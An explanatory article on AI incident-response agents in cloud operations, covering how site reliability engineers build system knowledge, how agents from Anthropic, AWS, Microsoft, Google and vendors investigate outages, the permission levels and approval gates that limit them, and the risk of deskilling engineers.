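# AI agents in cloud incident response and the skills of site reliability engineers

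## How cloud outages are handled and what on-call engineers know

Companies that run large online services keep engineers on call at all hours to respond when monitoring software detects a fault. Since 2024, cloud operators have given part of this work to incident agents, which are language models with tools that investigate a failure and propose a fix for the on-call engineer to approve or reject. It is unclear whether engineers who mostly approve such fixes keep the knowledge they need when a failure is new and the agent cannot solve it. In *What do we do, now that we're happy?*, Niall Murphy (2025) listed deskilling among the likely consequences of AI for these engineers and added that their memorized routines would grow stale. Murphy, an editor of Google's standard book on site reliability engineering, asked whether the skill is more like long division or surgery, but did not answer the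 question.

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running service that needs a response. Engineers call it an outage when users lose the service. Responders' titles vary by organisation (*Failures and Fixes*, 2020), but a common one is site reliability engineer (SRE). Google created this role more than two decades ago. According to *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, the company hired people with software and systems backgrounds to keep its services available, and reserved at least half of their time for engineering projects.

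### One incident, from alert to written review

Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, reconstructed 20 incidents from Google's internal records and interviews with the first responders. One began with a bad software release, probably the most common kind of incident.

A site reliability engineer (SRE) was in a meeting when she received a page, an urgent automatic alert. The front-end servers, which receive users' requests, were returning errors. More alerts arrived as she opened her dashboards, which display telemetry, the metrics, logs and request traces that a running system emits. She first did triage, which meant working out how many users the fault affected and whether it could wait. The error rates showed trouble in a few locations, and she suspected it would get much worse. She brought in teammates and opened a channel to warn other teams.

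She then had a teammate drain the unhealthy locations, which means steering traffic away from them, before she knew what was wrong. Draining is a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not anyone understands the cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells new SREs to put mitigation ahead of their instinct to look for the cause. It compares them to novice pilots, who learn to fly the airplane first and troubleshoot second, and acknowledges that newcomers from product development often find this approach unsettling.

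Once users were protected, she looked for the cause. The shape of an error graph helps narrow down the possibilities. A step suggests a sudden change that lasted, a spike suggests a sudden change that stopped, and a slope suggests a gradual rollout. She compared the start of the errors with recent changes to the service and to the services it relies on. Recent changes are a good place to begin because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. Logs and traces then confirmed that a new line of code was crashing the servers. She rolled the service back to its last stable version, brought the drained locations back, and checked that the errors had gone. She had mitigated the problem in under 20 minutes.

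Engineers usually restore service before anyone repairs the faulty code. Google's *On-Call* explains that draining can take effect in seconds and a rollback in minutes, while even a quick fix needs building and testing. A service that promises 99.99% availability can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that code bugs caused 21.5% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. However, a rollback does not restore data that the bad release has corrupted.

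After an incident, engineers do the slower work of root cause analysis, in which they try to establish what started the failure. Many prefer to speak of several contributing factors, none of which would have been enough alone. They write up the results in a postmortem, a review that sets out the timeline, the causes and the changes that should prevent a repeat, without blaming individuals. Google found that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including the analysis, the review and the bug fixes. The usual measure of incident response, mean time to resolution (MTTR), is the average time from the start of an incident (or from its detection, depending on the source) to its end. It therefore leaves out most of the hours engineers spend working out what happened and writing it down.

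### What system knowledge consists of

According to Google, finding a fault takes a general troubleshooting method and solid knowledge of the particular system. An engineer can use the method alone, reasoning from first principles, but this is usually slower and gives worse results. System knowledge covers how a system is built, behaves and fails, including what nobody has written down.

Much of what on-call engineers know is how services depend on one another. The Google Search team gave trainees a checklist for each component, and Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* reproduces a simplified entry for a server called Mixer. Before moving on, the trainee had to know where Mixer runs, how to roll back a release of it, and which of the services behind it are on the critical path, and why. The reasons matter in an incident because the component that raises the alert is often not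 the one that broke. The entry also named the experts and developers for Mixer, since on-call engineers need to know whom to call.

Engineers also rely on their memory of past failures. According to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an engineer who has met a class of fault before recognises its symptoms and goes straight to the likely cause, without the investigation a newcomer would need. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. Claude's servers store intermediate results for each conversation in a cache so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new word. When the cache fails, they have to redo a great deal of work at once. The graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear, which looks like a surge of users, and a new colleague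 would conclude that the service needs more servers. Someone who has been through this several times would look at the same telemetry and suspect the cache.

Experience also gives engineers a sense of which actions are dangerous, and another of Chan and Cooper's incidents shows what happens without it. While one engineer was investigating a drop in availability, a second noticed that a supporting service was close to its quota. He tried to raise the quota with a configuration change, but he misunderstood the tool and the change removed a server in one location. Error rates rose elsewhere, and he did not watch the change closely because he thought it was safe. The first engineer had to search the logs to discover that his colleague's change was contributing to the problem. The risk of an action also depends on when it is taken. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out in *AI in SRE*,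 a Google white paper, that draining a group of servers may carry little risk on a normal day but a high risk at a regional peak, when the remaining servers have no room for the extra traffic.

Fluency with commands determines how quickly an engineer can act on a correct diagnosis. One new Google team listed about two dozen skills to practise before going on call, including draining a cluster, rolling back a bad release, blocking unwanted traffic and adding capacity. Its members rehearsed the common ones in lab sessions to build what Google calls muscle memory.

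Only some of this knowledge is written down. Engineers write runbooks (playbooks at Google, troubleshooting guides at Microsoft), which list the steps for diagnosing or fixing a known kind of failure. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) observes that much of the rest stays in practitioners' heads. Documents go out of date quickly where systems change every week, and senior engineers notice this less than newcomers do because they keep track of the changes themselves. As an example of unwritten knowledge, Palcuie gives the reason a team never tested its backup database.

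### How engineers acquire it and keep it

Most Google SRE teams did not expect new hires to be ready for on-call duty until three to nine months had passed. Full competence in diagnosis may take longer. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) estimates that it takes up to several years with a team's services, depending on their scale and complexity. An engineer can safely go on call long before reaching that level. On one new Google team, senior members told recruits that nobody needed years of expertise to become reasonably proficient. The team's more experienced engineers took over as primary responders after three months, with the previous team as backup.

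Trainees start with old postmortems and the dependency checklist. They act out past outages in front of colleagues, repair faults that seniors have planted in a copy of the system, and shadow an experienced engineer's shifts, receiving the same alerts without having to act on them. Some teams then reverse the roles, and the newcomer handles the incident while the senior engineer diagnoses it independently without intervening. Google recommends all of these methods but concludes that "tackling real outages will always be more beneficial" for learning than hypothetical ones. Palcuie learned Claude's serving system by being the only person on call for it for three months, which he describes as fast, effective and really stressful. He thinks senior responders stand out because of the "scar tissue" they have from earlier failures and from watching others debug them.

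However, engineers do not learn from incidents automatically. Google strongly criticizes "trial by fire", in which a team gives a newcomer every incoming ticket and expects them to learn from the work. Teams that do this assume that people can learn the job purely by doing it, without reasoning about how the system works. Incidents seem to be valuable when the engineer has to think them through, preferably with someone available to explain them afterwards. These are the judgements of experienced practitioners and are not based on a controlled comparison of different ways of learning.

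Skills gained this way must be maintained, and Google accounted for that when it set the size of its rotations, the groups of engineers who take turns on call. It based the minimum size on workload. No engineer should spend more than 25% of their time on call, and two engineers, a primary and a secondary, are on duty at once. With week-long shifts, a single-site team therefore needs at least eight engineers, each on duty one week in four. For a service that two sites share, Google set the minimum at six per site.

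Google also warned against too little on-call work, which it called "operational underload". It said that engineers who are out of touch with production for long periods become overconfident or underconfident, and that the gaps in their knowledge come to light only when an incident occurs. Its remedy was to size teams so that everyone was on call at least once or twice a quarter. Google gave no maximum team size, but thirteen weeks with two on-call places each make 26 turns, enough for 26 engineers at one turn a quarter or 13 at two. Because Google wanted the typical on-call day to pass without an incident, an engineer with one turn a quarter might easily see nothing serious, which is one reason the company added regular exercises.

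Palcuie, who worked as an SRE at Google before joining Anthropic, gives another reason for small rotations. Engineers on a small team expect the same alert again next month, so they have much more reason to fix the fault behind it than they would if 50 or 100 engineers each took one turn a year.

Not everyone in the profession values on-call work so highly. An essay published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, argues for taking the "magic" out of it and compares using SREs as a buffer for operational chores to training wheels that they should remove quickly. Google's own view has changed. Its head of SRE expects engineers to be on call "a lot less" than now, in Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when the work no longer scales. The rotation rules therefore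 reflect what Google thought necessary while people did the repairs.

### Routine incidents and novel outages

On-call engineers get most of their practice from failures that somebody has seen before. In a study of a Microsoft email service over one year, *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) found that incidents with the same or similar causes often recurred within a short period, in some cases probably because the first response had not fixed the cause. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* cites earlier work in which 36.2% of the incidents with a troubleshooting guide occurred at least twice. Written procedures are very useful for such routine incidents. Google reports that a good playbook cuts the time to repair to roughly a third, a figure that *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* repeats.

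A novel outage is a failure for which the organisation has no runbook and no close precedent. A severe outage need not be novel. In a study of 152 high-severity incidents, also cited in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, documented procedures mitigated over 90%. Standard remedies can still work when the cause is unfamiliar. For example, draining traffic from a location can protect users from a bug that nobody has identified. Outages are harder to handle when the standard remedies do nothing or make matters worse.

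Google describes a case in which the usual explanations for a slowdown did not apply. A customer's application on Google's App Engine platform had become nearly ten times slower. The usual causes are a rise in traffic and a recent change, but the engineers could rule out both because traffic was flat apart from one brief spike and the last releases had gone out days earlier. No other application on the platform showed the symptom. The SREs passed the problem to the platform's developers, who also found nothing odd until one of them noticed a correlation in the data. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to major outages in which no single component fails. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

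A new kind of outage can look like a familiar one, and an engineer's memory of past incidents can then mislead them. When the same alert fires for the fourth time in a week, and an outside system caused the previous three, an engineer is strongly tempted to assume the same cause again. Google gives this as an example of confirmation bias under stress. To tell a real repeat from a lookalike, engineers need to know routine incidents well, and they learn this by handling the same incidents that seem most worth automating.

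### Automation before language models

Operators were automating this work long before language models, and the use of machine learning on operations data became known as AIOps. Its first task was anomaly detection, in which software learns the normal range of a metric, such as the request rate at a given hour, and raises an alert when measurements leave that range. This proved difficult in practice, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, because an unusual measurement doesn't always mean that users are affected, and a product launch can look like a failure. Because a single fault can trigger many alerts, operators also used software to group related alerts into one incident; Google aimed for close to one alert per incident. Engineers also wrote self-repair scripts that restart a crashed process, add servers as load rises or move traffic off a dead machine. Services that promise 99.999%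 availability may need such scripts, since they are allowed only about 80 seconds of downtime a quarter, which is too short for a person to respond.

Each kind of automation had limits, and people handled the rest. Google's automatic capacity systems, for example, added resources up to an authorised maximum and alerted an engineer only when they reached it. Google's general rule was that an alert should call for an action that the system cannot take itself. As the scripts improved, the incidents that still reached a person became less routine, a pattern that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described in industrial plants in 1983. Diagnosis remained manual longest. As *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* explains, an incident report rarely contains enough to explain a failure, so the engineer has to decide which further data to collect, how to get them and how to interpret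 them, and automated methods before language models could not collect this evidence. According to Palcuie, even in most mature systems, software detected incidents while people mitigated them and wrote the fixes.

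## How an AI incident agent works, from alert to approved fix

An incident agent takes on the diagnostic work that earlier automation left to people. Its language model can only produce text, so a surrounding program gives it tools, such as a search of the logs or a command that restarts a server. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This cycle repeats until the model reaches a conclusion or proposes a fix. The cycle can run without a person, so each operator has to decide where to involve one.

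### From incident reports to live systems

The earliest language models for this work had no tools. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on Microsoft's incident records. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) credit that study with the first use of fine-tuned language models on cloud incident reports.

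The study drew on 44,340 incidents from 1,759 services. For each one, the model received only the title and summary written when the incident was opened and had to suggest a cause and a mitigation. Ahmed and colleagues limited the input so the model would start with no more information than the on-call engineer had. In one example, a customer could not attach a virtual machine to a workspace and kept getting connection timeouts. The recorded cause was that the product does not let a private machine join a public workspace directly, and the recorded mitigation was a task to improve the documentation.

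After removing duplicates from Microsoft's incident records, Ahmed and colleagues had 57,520 root causes but only 8,300 mitigations as training material, because the mitigations came from postmortems, which engineers do not write for every incident. They also discarded the tables and images in the incident summaries because the models could read only text, and acknowledged that they might have lost critical information.

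A few months later, *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* objected that a title and summary often leave out the evidence needed to identify the cause. For example, one alert in Microsoft's email service showed only that connections to a front-door server were failing. It gave no sign that the server had run out of network ports and could no longer look up addresses.

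The same paper introduced RCACopilot, which collects data before the model makes its prediction. For each type of alert, experienced engineers build a handler, which is a fixed sequence of steps that gathers the relevant logs, metrics and traces. The model uses this data to predict the category of cause and write an explanation. Microsoft had already been collecting data this way for more than four years, so the new part was the model's interpretation of it.

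RCACopilot still needed an engineer to know in advance what evidence an alert would require. RCAgent, which a team working with Alibaba Cloud presented later in 2023, let the model choose its tools and decide the next step after each result.

Once a model could query a live system, it could check hypotheses as well as suggest them, and it could investigate alerts for which nobody had prepared a handler. Operators also had less need to retrain it when their services changed. The need for retraining had been a serious drawback of fine-tuning, because a model trained on old incidents tends to invent more of its answers as the system changes. But a model with access to commands could run harmful ones, so operators had to decide which to allow.

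### Forty-four missing tests

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes in detail one such agent at work. Its main author, Sachin Malhotra, is on the team that runs Anthropic's continuous integration (CI), the system that automatically builds and tests changes to the company's code. Claude has been the first responder to failures in that system for several months.

At ten o'clock one night a colleague told Malhotra, who was on call, that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. In the past he would have fetched his laptop and spent an hour investigating. This time he asked Claude in the team's Slack channel what it could see. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off without a new release. The tests had disappeared when the flag went on that morning, and Claude said it was safe to turn it off. Malhotra asked his colleague to do so. Three minutes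 later Claude reported that the rules that had skipped the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

The agent did the diagnosis and checking, and a person made the change. Malhotra had to decide whether to accept the explanation, which he could do quickly because a feature flag is easy to turn back on if the explanation proves wrong.

Claude delivers its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and its quickest reports have identified the root cause within four. This work used to take an hour, but 14 minutes is still slow for some customer-facing services. A service that promises 99.99% availability is allowed about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, and would have used all of it before the median first analysis arrived. Its engineers would still need to drain traffic or roll back a release before they had an explanation. Malhotra writes that Claude "doesn't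 always get it right the first time" but does not say how often it is wrong, and Anthropic sells the product he describes.

### From the trigger to the record

An investigation usually starts with an alert, and the operator sets rules for what happens next. Malhotra's team keeps these rules in an instruction file. In his example, Claude pages the on-call engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release window, and otherwise makes a note. Employees can also start an investigation by posting in the channel or opening an incident on an internal page.

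Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, sells an agent that starts investigating as soon as an alert comes in. AWS made it generally available on 31 March 2026 as AWS DevOps Agent and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent. It includes a triage agent that assesses severity and links repeat tickets to the main investigation, so they do not start investigations of their own.

Next, the agent needs a description of the system. AWS's agent maps a customer's resources and their dependencies, indexes the code and tracks recent releases. Malesevic and Heiser write in *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* that Google's internal agents combine telemetry with data on how systems are arranged and depend on one another before they form hypotheses. Google's trainees had to learn much the same material about the Mixer server before going on call.

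NeuBird, which sells incident agents, uses general-purpose language models and concentrates on building this map. Its president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, thinks the models already do a pretty good job and that the harder problem is keeping the picture of the customer's system current (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*).

Teams supply the rest in runbooks and in instruction files that the agent loads when relevant. Runbooks written for people can be a poor guide for an agent. One of Microsoft's covered "poisoned messages", which make its mail system unhealthy. It included a step to check the logs but no instructions for doing so, and it did not immediately mention a new table of errors that would have helped. An experienced engineer can fill such gaps from memory, but someone has to write the missing steps down for an agent. Google now has agents that write new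 playbooks and revise existing ones based on how responders used them during incidents.

Malhotra's instruction file for a single class of bug, which he calls "shadow divergence", is 617 lines long and contains every step he takes in a typical investigation. He made it by working through a real incident with Claude, one exchange at a time, and then having Claude write the file from that session. Creating the file therefore required an engineer who already knew how to investigate that kind of bug. A novel outage has no such file, so the agent has to rely on its general training and the telemetry.

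Once the context is loaded, the agent starts to query. At Anthropic, an orchestrating agent creates several sub-agents that each examine one dependency or source of data, such as the logs, the code repository or the chat channels of other incidents. The sub-agents save time by working in parallel, and they help with the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. In AWS's product, a customer's own agent automatically hands work to a sub-agent when it nears that limit. AWS runs the investigating agent's code in an isolated environment that lets it read the customer's cloud resources but not change or delete them.

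The orchestrator then compares the findings and presents the explanation that fits them best, with the evidence for it. AWS shows engineers a running summary with the current hypothesis and next steps. They can send the agent information it lacks or, since October, split off a copy of the investigation to pursue a different idea. Malhotra's team steers Claude similarly through the chat channel.

An agent's explanation can be plausible and still be wrong, and published success stories are a weak check on whether it is right. One of AWS's best-known examples is Zenchef, a restaurant software company that had a problem while its engineers were busy with a hackathon. The agent ruled out authentication, turned to recent deployments and found the root cause in 20 to 30 minutes. In its announcement of general availability, AWS attributed the problem to wrongly configured permissions on a server,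 but its current product page blames new code that could not handle an unfamiliar value in the database. At least one of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete, yet AWS presents the investigation as a success in both.

The proposed fix may be a command, a configuration change or a code change. At Anthropic it is most often a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Claude also recommends when to drain part of a cluster and how to add capacity when demand surges. Since July 2026, AWS's agent has shown proposed mitigations inside the investigation, so engineers receive the diagnosis and remedy together instead of having to work out the remedy themselves. They can revise the mitigations before applying them. The product's change log, AWS's *What's new*, describes investigation and mitigation as "a single automated flow".

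If the agent will carry out the fix itself, it normally waits at an approval gate until a person accepts the action. After the change, it queries the system again to see whether the symptom is gone. This check catches a fix that had no effect, but it is less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis if the fix happens to clear the alert, because the agent is often checking the same telemetry that led to the wrong diagnosis.

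Finally, Claude adds each resolved incident to a file called lessons.md, with the cause, the fix and any pitfall worth remembering. It reads this file at the start of every investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the permanent instructions. One entry is a reminder to "query the data first, then theorize", added after Malhotra himself had assumed a cause from a configuration file before looking at the metrics.

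Other operators have built similar memory systems. AWS's agent records a "reflection" when an engineer corrects one of its investigations, so it can avoid the same mistake the next time the alarm fires. Google's AI Insights continuously reviews known incidents and makes the lessons available to Google's agents, which also draft postmortems. The drafts save engineers effort but reduce their part in writing the reviews that new colleagues learn from.

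### How much an agent may do

Operators give agents different amounts of authority, from reading data to changing a live system unaided. *NeuBird AI sets trust model for production AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a four-level scheme that NeuBird published in August 2026. At level 0 the agent reads data and recommends actions. At level 1 it prepares actions but needs a person's explicit approval for any that are unfamiliar or high-stakes. At level 2 it carries out routine, low-risk repairs by itself, within limits on what it may touch and how much damage a mistake could do. At level 3 it runs high-confidence operations inside a closed part of the customer's network, with automatic cut-offs and rollback. An agent moves up based on verified performance and cannot promote itself.

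NeuBird's lowest level covers two different arrangements. The agent may only investigate, leaving the engineer to work out a remedy, or it may also name the remedy. In both cases the engineer makes the change, as Malhotra's colleague did with the feature flag. Once the agent executes approved actions, the engineer no longer needs to find the right tool or remember the command. Engineers then rarely use the muscle memory that Google's new teams built in lab sessions, even though a person is still formally in charge.

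Resolve AI, another vendor, keeps its agent close to the bottom of this scale. The agent can suggest silencing a noisy alert or reverting a suspect code change, but a person must approve every action. It cannot directly change settings on the customer's monitoring platforms, according to Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions*.

A single team can use several levels at once. The kit Anthropic publishes for other companies sets up a read-only agent, but Malhotra has a separate agent that holds his own permissions and releases new code in stages. It sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for trouble and turns the feature flag up or down automatically. The level depends on the kind of action as well as the agent. Turning down a flag during a staged release is routine and easy to reverse, while a change to a shared database may be neither.

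An approval gate slows incident response. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users feel human review defeats the purpose of automation because agents are constantly waiting for people. A gate also protects a system only if approvers understand the proposed fix and are prepared to refuse it, and requiring their approval does not ensure that they check what they accept.

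### What AWS, Microsoft and Google allow by default

AWS's agent could not change customers' systems until 25 August 2026, when AWS introduced "directed actions", which are operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that only read data are available by default. To turn on actions that create or modify anything, a customer must give the agent a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's account, and then enable actions in the settings.

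The ready-made policy for this role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), is meant for changes that an operator has approved, and it covers nearly everything except services that manage identities and credentials. However, AWS treats the role's permissions as an upper limit. According to Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026), when an engineer approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on those resources. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains. This is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model to ask first, because without approval the agent has no credentials to make the change.

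Even with approval, the agent will not take some actions. It will not delete resources, and AWS's documentation tells operators to do that themselves with their own credentials. It also will not change the permission boundaries that constrain it or pass a role to another service, since it could use these actions to expand its access indirectly.

Takayama tested the feature on two faults from an AWS demonstration. For the first, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a mitigation plan but could not carry it out. The role's permissions allowed the agent to restore the rule, but that action was not on AWS's list. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, and once Takayama gave it, the agent added the route and restored the application.

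The faults were staged and had simple fixes, so the tests show how the controls behave but little about how well the agent diagnoses faults. The first test does show that an agent can work out a repair it is not allowed to make. The engineer must then be able to make that repair by hand.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent also starts with only "Reader" access, so it cannot change anything until the customer explicitly grants it write permissions by assigning further roles. The "Contributor" role on a group of resources lets the agent manage everything in the group, while a custom role can restrict it to named actions. According to Microsoft, the agent never executes delete commands, whatever its role, and sends users to the Azure website instead. It also cannot run commands on Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and encryption keys, or modify a resource that someone has locked as read-only.

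Microsoft's documentation compares the work before and after the agent is introduced. Before, an engineer finds the faulty resource and clicks through several screens to fix it. Afterwards, the procedure is "Ask agent, approve, done". On knowledge, the comparison lists "One engineer knows the fix" before and "Agent applies learned patterns consistently" after. Microsoft presents this as an improvement, and it is one when that engineer is asleep or has left the company. But the new procedure also works just as well on an ordinary night if no engineer knows the fix.

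Google's agents are internal tools, so they have no default setting for customers to change. Google lets them act more independently than the other two companies' agents do by default. Malesevic and Heiser describe agents that investigate incidents and "in some cases" mitigate them autonomously. Alerts also pass through AI handlers that can resolve many problems before an engineer sees them. Google assigns each agent an identity with its own roles and permissions, and it tracks how autonomous its systems are. Before applying a mitigation, an agent can consult the risk categories Google has attached to past incidents.

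Google also set principles for using these agents. Ordinary automation that already works does not need to be replaced with AI. An agent must be able to explain what it did, why, and which options it rejected. Business continuity plans must allow for AI failures, and each agent needs a well-defined backup, either automated or manual. A manual backup requires people who can still do the work themselves.

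### Undoing a fix

Letting an agent act, with or without approval, is safer when someone can reverse the action. A feature flag can go back to its earlier setting, and a release can roll back to the last stable version. Resolve AI rates the alert silences it proposes as low risk because an engineer can cancel them at any time.

Repairs with several steps are harder to reverse. Stratus, a research agent from 2025, treats an attempted repair as a transaction, a group of changes that either all stand or are all undone. It records how to reverse its changes as it makes them. If the system is worse off than before the attempt, Stratus undoes the changes in reverse order and can then try another repair.

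The idea comes from databases, where one program controls all the data and can restore them. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that an agent's task may edit files, insert rows into a database, update a configuration and call an outside web service. Each of these systems keeps its own versions, if it keeps any. The paper proposes attaching one identifier to everything an agent does in a task, across all systems. To abort the task, the controlling program would look up every change with that identifier. It would restore a saved copy where one exists and otherwise perform a compensating action, a new operation that offsets the old one. For example, if an agent had added ten servers, the program would remove ten.

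Undoing an agent's changes is harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. *Tracking State Footprints* leaves open whether the program should reverse a whole task or a single step, and when it should let the agent repair a half-finished change instead. On-call engineers face the same choice when a mitigation goes wrong partway through.

Some effects of a repair cannot be undone. A rollback does not recover the requests that users lost while a bad change was live, and restarting a server erases whatever it held only in memory, including evidence of the fault. An undo mechanism also has to detect that the repair has made things worse. If the telemetry does not capture the damage, as with slow corruption of stored data, the agent may count the repair as a success and leave it in place.

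### The announcements of late 2026

At re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, which began at the end of November 2026, vendors proposed giving agents a larger role in directing incident response. NeuBird introduced Incident Command, which puts its agent in the role of incident commander, the person who coordinates everyone else during a serious incident. According to Stevens, the agent brings people in when it needs their judgement. The agent therefore has to recognise when it needs an engineer's help, whereas at AWS and Anthropic an engineer decides when to accept the agent's help. Recognising this is hardest when a new kind of outage resembles a familiar one, because nothing may prompt the agent to ask.

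Ramakrishnan said that Incident Command also handles security flaws. The agent identifies a patch, has the customer's systems build it and helps to deploy it, subject to the customer's own policies and approvals. He said this takes "milliseconds to seconds". No engineer can read and approve a patch in that time, so approval can only mean a rule that the customer set beforehand. That is closer to level 2 or 3 of NeuBird's own scheme than to a person approving each patch. The speed is the vendor's claim, and it leaves little time to build and test the patch.

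AWS announced Greenlight on 1 December, and the service is available as a preview. A company writes down the limits its agents must stay within, and Greenlight verifies that the agents cannot cross them. It does this with automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that proves statements by mathematical logic. Wheatley describes a service for business agents in general, such as those that book flights, move money or handle customer service. Greenlight is not specifically for incident response, but an operator might use the same approach to guarantee that an incident agent never deletes a database or touches more than one location at a time.

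Such a guarantee would cover only part of what an approver has to judge. Draining a group of servers could satisfy every rule and still cause an outage during a regional peak in demand if no rule covered spare capacity. Someone who knows the particular system has to foresee that danger when setting the limits or notice it when the agent proposes the action.

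## The case for handing incidents to agents

Some practitioners and most vendors want agents to take over much of incident response. They argue that this would free engineers from routine repairs, share knowledge that only a few people hold, make newcomers useful sooner and help teams keep up with systems that are growing too fast for them.

### Relief from routine repairs

Palcuie calls on-call work "a tax we levy on humans" because systems still need people to look after them. He describes an engineer on a rotation of four who gets an alert at 3 a.m., goes back to sleep, wakes again at 4:30 because another database has broken, and has to look presentable at a 9 a.m. meeting. No single alert is that bad, and Palcuie says he likes a good incident. But the harm to sleep, attention and relationships adds up, and he dislikes it when people treat it as a badge of honour.

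Palcuie also thinks engineers should spend their time preventing incidents. Early in his career, a senior colleague told him that nobody gets promoted for fixing them. He disagreed at first, but came to see that companies expect senior engineers to be able to fix outages and promote those who make a whole class of outages impossible. If agents could handle obvious rollbacks and other standard fixes, which Palcuie calls a "big if", engineers could concentrate on prevention. PagerDuty, which sells alerting software and agents, describes the same problem in *How AI Agents Are Redefining the SRE Role* (2025), saying that teams spend so much time on repeat incidents that they have little left to remove the causes.

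So far, surveys do not show that AI has freed up this time. Catchpoint, a monitoring company, asks reliability engineers every year how much of their work is toil, meaning repetitive tasks of little lasting value. The median was 34% in Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), which had 418 respondents in July and August 2025. Catchpoint had earlier reported a rise from 25% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, after five years of decline. Its accounts of the latest change conflict, though none shows a fall. A Catchpoint article from February 2026 gives the previous year's figure as 20%, and another describes toil as roughly unchanged.

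In Catchpoint's survey, 49% of respondents said AI had reduced toil, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had increased toil. Among directors, 60% reported a reduction, compared with 38% of engineers. Catchpoint suggests that directors notice the quicker summaries, while engineers have to check the AI's output and maintain the tools. It also mentions a hypothesis from Google's DORA research programme that teams fill the time they save with more operational work. However, the survey covered AI tools in general and closed months before AWS's agent became generally available, so it is weak evidence about incident agents.

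### Knowledge for whoever is on call

Traversal, another vendor, argues in *AI for SRE* that companies keep their most valuable operational knowledge where it is most easily lost, in the heads of senior engineers. Those engineers leave, and the documents that remain soon describe systems that no longer exist. Traversal argues that if an agent keeps the record up to date, a junior engineer at 3 a.m. has the same information as the most senior person on the team, and the company loses less knowledge when someone resigns.

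Pooled knowledge could also help with incidents that cross team boundaries. Traversal says many incidents are "genuinely novel but not genuinely hard". They are difficult because the cause lies several services away from the symptom, and no single team knows all the services in between. An agent that can trace the problem through all of those services would let a first-line operator find the cause without waking an expert from each team.

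AWS's agent traced a disruption at Western Governors University, an early customer, to the configuration of a small cloud program. AWS says the knowledge needed to explain the disruption had existed only in internal documentation that nobody had discovered.

Palcuie's experience suggests that written lessons don't fully replace an engineer's judgement. Claude has mistaken cache failures for a shortage of servers, as newcomers do, and Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. Adding the lesson to its instruction file fixed that case, but Claude still confused correlation with cause in other situations. An engineer who has made this mistake may learn to distrust similar graphs.

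People also have to be able to tell when the record is wrong. Palcuie has seen what he calls a "loss of truth" when AI-written postmortems circulate without review. His team tells Claude to insert a to-do wherever it is uncertain, and treats a postmortem as official only once someone has resolved every to-do.

### Newcomers who contribute early

Palcuie was reading logs by hand to find out why some of Anthropic's servers were crashing. A teammate who had joined two or three months earlier, and was not yet trained for on-call work, gave the logs to Claude instead. Claude found the file, the line number and the failed check before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. The newcomer then asked how the crashes were distributed and learned that they affected two independent hardware platforms, so there was no need to ask the cloud providers about a hardware fault. Palcuie thinks the newcomer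 did better than the experienced engineers because he was not in the habit of reading logs by hand.

LG CNS, a Korean technology company, reports a similar effect in its evaluation of AWS's agent. For engineers less familiar with a system, investigations that had taken several days took 30 to 40 minutes, although people still had to check some of the results. Traversal says newcomers become productive on call within weeks instead of months. If that holds generally, companies could share night shifts among more people and rely less on a few veterans.

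These examples show what a newcomer can do with an agent, which may be very different from what the same person could do without one. Palcuie also points out that Claude was collecting evidence and had not yet reasoned about the cause. An engineer who knows which line crashed still has to find out why the bad data reached it and whether a rollback is safe. Palcuie also worries about how newcomers will learn, but that is an argument against delegation.

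### Systems that outgrow their teams

Google's Malesevic and Heiser write that AI lets developers deliver "orders of magnitude more code", which creates more opportunities for failure. Constant releases and more varied hardware also make the systems harder to understand. Palcuie cites a 2023 prediction by an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, that people would write so much more software as it got cheaper that the added complexity would cancel out the gains from better tools. No company can increase its on-call staff by orders of magnitude, so without agents, some incidents may not be investigated.

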